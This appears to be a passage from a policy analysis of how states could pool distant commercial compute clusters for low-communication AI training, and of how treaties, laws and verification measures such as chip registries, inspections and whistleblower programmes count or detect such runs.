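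Some owners might cooperate voluntarily. Fang Lei of the Chinese computing provider Jiuzhang told the same newspaper that a model developer could rent chips from his company and a competitor and use them together over a fast private network. He wanted customers, not providers, to decide how to combine the capacity. Renting 200,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days would cost about $1.3 billion at the price quoted earlier for Nvidia's B200 chips. Most large states could pay that, although renting so many at once would drive up the price.

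Without enough volunteers, a government would need legal powers to requisition capacity or give its own work priority. The Chinese industry ministry's plan describes a market-led system promoted by the government, which doesn't go that far. In an emergency a government could impose much stricter rules, but it would still have to decide which companies and public services would lose the use of their chips.

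### Efficiency or chips

The best argument for pooling is that training across distant sites now takes surprisingly little extra computation. The estimates for 20 sites range from 1.4 to 2.3 times what a single cluster would need. According to figures Rahman cites, better pretraining methods reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year, so using 1.8 times the computation sets a developer back by only six or seven months. The extra computation needed may also fall with newer optimisers and larger models.

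The links between clusters are affordable, and Li and colleagues have trained a 100-billion-parameter model across up to nine clusters. Reinforcement learning is even easier to distribute. A state willing to spend more could lay enough fibre for ordinary synchronised training, as Epoch AI proposes in its 10-gigawatt study, and so avoid the penalty of low-communication training.

Those who think chips matter more can accept all of this, because a penalty of 1.8 is small compared with the shortage of chips. Even with no penalty, the 20 clusters would complete only 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, about a fifth of what the largest current runs probably use. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, an essential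 component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028.

China's choices support this view. It has good reasons to combine its clusters and has built a national network to help, yet its largest documented joint run used a little over 10,000 chips. 周 and colleagues expect developers of large general models to prefer two or three sites that have the same owner and chips and are close together if possible. China is also concentrating its new capacity. By March 2026, the eight national computing hubs had more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to the *People's Daily* article.

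For a country that never had enough chips, the shortage is clearly the main problem, and pooling can only make better use of the chips it has. The situation is different if a treaty closes large sites in a country that already has many chips elsewhere. Its commercial clusters could still have enough hardware for a large run, and a penalty of about a factor of 2 would do little to prevent one. The state's ability to carry out the run would depend mostly on its power over the clusters' owners and on whether the treaty also restricted using the clusters together.

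## How rules could count clusters that are linked

A treaty could count the 20 pooled clusters in the last section's example in several ways. It could add up all the FLOP used to train one model, wherever the chips are, or count the chips at each site. It could also treat several sites as one cluster, either because a fast link joins them or because they work on the same job. Current laws and proposals use most of these approaches, and whether a low-communication run falls under a rule depends on which approach the rule uses.

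### What the texts count

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, is the strictest published proposal. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards AI far more capable than humans, for decades if necessary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Grok 4's training used about 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site.

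The draft also sets a very low cluster threshold, requiring states to register and monitor every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. One reason for that number is that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them exceed 25 Gbps in total, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

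The laws now in force in Europe and California count only FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. An explanatory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data in that total. California's SB 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both laws give developers extra duties for larger runs, such as assessing and reporting risks, but don't ban those runs.

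US Executive Order 14110 set one threshold for models and another for clusters. President Biden signed it in October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A successor order from 2026 relies on voluntary oversight. The 2023 text, on govinfo, required companies to report any cluster that was "physically co-located in a single datacenter", had internal links above 100 Gbps and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes roughly 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic or 100,000 in 16-bit.

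The table shows how each rule would apply to the 20-site example if the rule were in force in that country. The run uses 10²⁷ FLOP, and each site has 10,000 H100-equivalents and a 4 Gbps link.

| Rule | Threshold | Does it cover the run? |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, training limit | 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes, 1,000 times over |
| MIRI draft, cluster threshold | 16 H100-equivalents | Yes, at every site |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, 100 times over |
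| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, 10 times over |
| Executive Order 14110, models | 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes, 10 times over |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters | 10²⁰ operations per second at one site | No |

Each site in the example can perform only a fifth of the operations in the last row, and the words "single datacenter" mean that each one is counted separately.

### Which words catch low-communication training

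A limit on total FLOP is slightly stricter for a run spread across distant sites than for one in a single cluster, because the scattered run needs more computation to produce an equally good model. With a compute penalty of 1.8, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP across 20 sites produces a model only as good as one trained with 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP in a single cluster.

Tests based on the speed of a link work badly. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the draft's limit of 25 Gbps is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside data centres. The limit would catch conventional training across sites, but not Google's run across four American regions, which used links of 2 to 5 Gbps. Core Automation's link, at exactly 25 Gbps, isn't above the limit either. The draft also doesn't specify which links to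 include when summing bandwidth. The links in the example come to 80 Gbps if they all count together, but no site comes close to the limit if each counts separately.

The clause about performing workloads together applies at any speed, so it has no such gap. For commercial clusters it adds little to MIRI's draft, which already covers each one. It would matter far more in a treaty with a higher threshold. Under the 10,000-chip rule imagined in the first section, four clusters of 9,000 chips would each be exempt, but with this clause they would count as one cluster of 36,000 as soon as they trained a model together.

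The clause is weak because nobody can check compliance by looking at the hardware. Inspectors can count chips and measure links, but to find out whether two clusters work together, they have to know what both are computing. MIRI conceded this about its own draft, noting that "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". Finding one cluster doesn't prove that it took part in a prohibited run, and it doesn't lead inspectors directly to the others.

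Using the efficiency model described in the last section, Rahman concluded in 2026 that small unregistered clusters could together exceed the training limits in the draft and in existing laws. In response, MIRI amended its definition so that a cluster also needs registration if its chips together have more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

The earlier definition counted only speed, and some chips have far more memory relative to their speed than others. With less memory at each site, a secret network would have to use a smaller model or split it between sites, and either choice would waste computation.

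Rahman estimates that the amendment would force a secret network to use about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about 50%. MIRI wrote in its announcement, a month before the paper, that the cost "nearly doubles" for frontier-scale models. The two estimates may refer to runs of different sizes, but neither text explains the difference. The number of sites probably matters more than the cost, because each extra site makes discovery more likely.

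The amendment would affect few ordinary users. Workstations with four to eight chips would stay below the limit, and so would a standard server with eight H100s, which has 640 GB of memory.

### What each measure could observe

Rahman also rated six measures against secret networks of small clusters, separately for private actors and for states. The ratings are judgements, not test results. Rahman recommends the first four measures in the table and advises against the last two.

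| Measure | What it could reveal | Against private actors | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | Who owns which chips, and roughly where they are | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | What insiders know, including the purpose of a run | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory threshold | More of the clusters that can hold a large model | Medium | Medium | Low |
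| Short-notice inspections | The equipment and records at a site | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | Nothing, but they slow the exchange of updates | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | How much data goes where, but rarely its content | Very low | Very low | Medium |

**Chip registries.** A registry records who owns each chip and every sale, transfer and disposal. It suits this problem well because a scattered run needs more chips than a single cluster does for the same result, so hiding one would mean keeping more chips out of the records. MIRI's draft would also require states to update their registries every 90 days, include the connections between chips, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

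**Location checks** would show whether the chips are where the register puts them. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. If the reply arrives over fibre within 2 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 200 km away, because light in fibre can't make a longer round trip in that time. The check doesn't show what the chip is computing. Most chips in use today can't perform it, and Rahman expects that to remain true for as long as they stay in service. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chip features that could withstand secret tampering by a state.

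**Limits on communication.** Another proposed chip feature would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Rahman believes this would directly block the exchanges DiLoCo needs. That seems too optimistic if the limit applies only to fast connections, because a site in the 20-site example needs just 4 Gbps for 10,000 chips, or 0.4 Mbps per chip. A limit low enough to block this traffic would probably also hinder ordinary cloud customers.

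Limiting the connections *inside* a site is more promising, because each replica still needs a fast internal network. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could restrict the bandwidth between a cluster's chips so that the chips can run finished models but can't train new ones efficiently. Low-communication methods may make this restriction less effective over time, since they also work between small groups of chips. Kryś and colleagues similarly suggest basing export controls more on a server's internal networking equipment and memory speed.

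**Whistleblower rewards.** Every additional site needs people to install and maintain it, so a scattered run has more potential informants than a single cluster. Rahman's proposal is modelled on an American programme that pays informants on financial crime 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill to offer similar rewards for reports of illegal chip exports. Rahman rates these programmes as weak against states because one country's programme can't easily reach employees in another. MIRI's draft tries to address this by having member states offer asylum to informants and their families.

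**Short-notice inspections** can produce physical evidence, and even one site may hold records that point to others. As a precedent, Rahman cites the US–Russian nuclear inspections that began in 2011, at 18 a year. Because methods like Decoupled DiLoCo keep working when a site drops out, Rahman advises coordinated inspections of all the suspected sites.

MIRI's draft gives a country 24 hours to open a site to inspectors. But the coalition's Executive Council must first approve each inspection by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious but wouldn't produce evidence.

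Rahman rates **traffic monitoring** lowest, because almost all internet traffic is encrypted and low-communication training produces so little traffic. Kryś and colleagues are a little more hopeful, and think that if cloud providers shared their records, how much data a cluster exchanges and with which addresses might reveal a training run split across clusters.

The draft also restricts research on distributed training that would make it possible to develop superintelligence outside monitored sites. DiLoCo is already public, so the restriction comes too late to keep it from being used. It could still slow work on the main weakness of these methods, which is that quality drops with dozens of replicas. Companies would object because the same research helps them handle hardware failures in permitted work.

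### Clusters that are already known

Most of these measures are meant to find undeclared clusters, but the commercial clusters that a state might pool are not hidden. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to be able to find sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. They propose registering all clusters above 10,000 on the treaty's first day and those above 1,000 within ten days.

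Inspectors would then know the owner, address and size of all 20 clusters in the example. They would still have to find out whether the chips were serving customers or training a model and, if training, whether other sites were training the same model.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate these tasks clearly. One is to check that the declared uses of AI chips are true and comply with the rules. The other is to make sure there are no undeclared uses, either at known data centres or in hidden ones, including "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". For both tasks, they propose six largely independent layers of evidence:

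- security features in the chips, which could keep a protected log of their work
- devices that record the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work
- sensors for power use and similar signals, combined with repeating part of the declared work on trusted computers
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Ideally, each layer could verify compliance on its own. The last three layers need little preparation, but their success depends on people and is hard to predict. Baker and colleagues expect that the first three could be circumvented until researchers improve them substantially. Commercial clusters also hold customers' data and companies' models, so inspectors would need ways to check the work without seeing its content.

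#### Accounting for chip time

Together, the 20 clusters could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, in about 2.3 hours, which is 0.1% of their capacity over 100 days. If inspectors had to rule out a forbidden run only by adding up chip time, they would have to account for 99.9% of the chip time across all 20 sites. Power meters are unlikely to be that precise, and satellite estimates are much rougher. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could leave almost 10% of the capacity unaccounted for and still rule out a forbidden run.

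Baker and colleagues designed their layers for larger runs, which use thousands of chips for several months. For instance, 3,000 H100s at 30% of peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, 14 times MIRI's limit. A treaty with a very low limit therefore can't rely on accounting alone where large commercial clusters keep operating. It would also need to restrict what the chips can do, as the internal bandwidth limits above would. Under MIRI's draft, chips must be switched off if inspectors can't verify their use well enough.

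#### Showing that clusters act together

Counting each site separately isn't enough either. If 20 sites split the work on a 10²⁴ FLOP model equally, each performs only 5 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft would allow with approval.

A shared run leaves evidence in the weights it produces. Suppose the operator of one cluster declares an independent training run and gives inspectors its data, code and saved weights. If the inspectors repeat a part of the run that included an exchange with other sites, they won't get the same weights, because they lack the other sites' contributions. Records from different sites should also show closely related weights at about the same time. Either test could show that several clusters were training one model, as long as the records are complete and come from equipment the inspectors trust. MIRI's draft allows inspectors to rerun declared work, but this use of reruns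 has not been tried on a real low-communication run.

A simpler rule would require operators to declare which model each training job contributes to and which other sites take part. Inspectors could then add up the FLOP for each model and focus on checking the declarations.

#### An open breach

None of this would stop a state from openly breaking the treaty by ordering its companies to train one model together. Inspectors would notice, and other countries would have to decide how to respond. Scher and colleagues suggest diplomacy and sanctions first, then stronger measures to disrupt the project.

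The compute penalty gives those countries more time. The 20-site run takes 100 days to reach slightly more than Grok 4's scale, whereas the same chips in one cluster would take about 56. But a run with independent replicas is harder to interrupt, because it can survive the loss of several sites. Partly for this reason, MIRI's draft lets the coalition's technical body require states to gather their chips in fewer places. Having fewer sites makes the chips easier to watch and disable. It would also remove much of the need for low-communication training if the state broke the treaty.

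### The dispute over compute thresholds

In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* (late 2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that thresholds based on computation were already becoming outdated and wouldn't last. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more small companies. If a government raises the threshold, the rule misses smaller models that have become as capable as older, larger ones. Ball noted that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months.

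American officials had proposed that data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train a very large model. Ball pointed out that a customer could avoid this check by splitting a training run among several data centres and staying below the threshold at each one. At the time, Ball wasn't sure that this would work across different owners, long distances or different kinds of chip.

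Later runs have removed much of that doubt. Core Automation's run handled long distances and different chips, and Covenant-72B's handled different owners, although both runs were small. But Ball's argument about dividing a run applies to thresholds for a single facility or provider, whereas the EU and California thresholds apply to everything that goes into a model. Dividing the work therefore doesn't take a developer below them.

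A more serious objection is that thresholds become outdated, and all three texts allow for this. The European Commission can amend its threshold. From 2027, California must review its definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses unless the Executive Council approves it within 30 days. The draft's limits on research also aim to make its thresholds go out of date more slowly.

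Kryś and colleagues are more concerned with detecting runs and shutting them down than with thresholds. They warn that customer checks and cloud workload monitoring are not developing fast enough to deal with runs split among providers. In a fully decentralised network, machines would organise themselves and replace any that failed, so authorities would have nobody to hold accountable and no obvious way to stop the training.

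That is a good reason to watch projects like Covenant's, but it doesn't apply to a pool of commercial clusters, where every site has an owner, a power supply and a central team giving it work. A government can order all of them to stop. Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication training doesn't reduce the computation a model needs. They expect the largest companies to stay ahead and export controls on chips to remain useful.

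The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even counting all their sites together. A government can track those companies' chip purchases wherever they install the chips. Cloud companies already collect data on their customers' use, and could share it to reveal a customer who splits a training run among several providers.

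This is convincing for a government that supervises its own companies. Transformer's claim that distant sites would need huge amounts of new fibre, which would be easy to spot, is now less convincing. It holds for ordinary synchronised training at frontier scale, but the 20 clusters in the example could manage with ordinary business lines. Transformer also warns that reinforcement learning could make monitoring harder because it needs less communication, and Cursor has since used it to train a commercial model across several regions.

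Concentrated ownership is also less reassuring if the government itself organises the run, because it then has only a few companies to persuade or compel. The small number of owners helps foreign inspectors too, but they can't simply trust purchase records and customer data that the same government controls. Heim also worked on the report by Baker and colleagues, which deals with states determined to hide a breach and reaches more cautious conclusions. It concludes that the technical tools for that case still need years of work, and that today's methods depend mainly on informants, interviews and intelligence.
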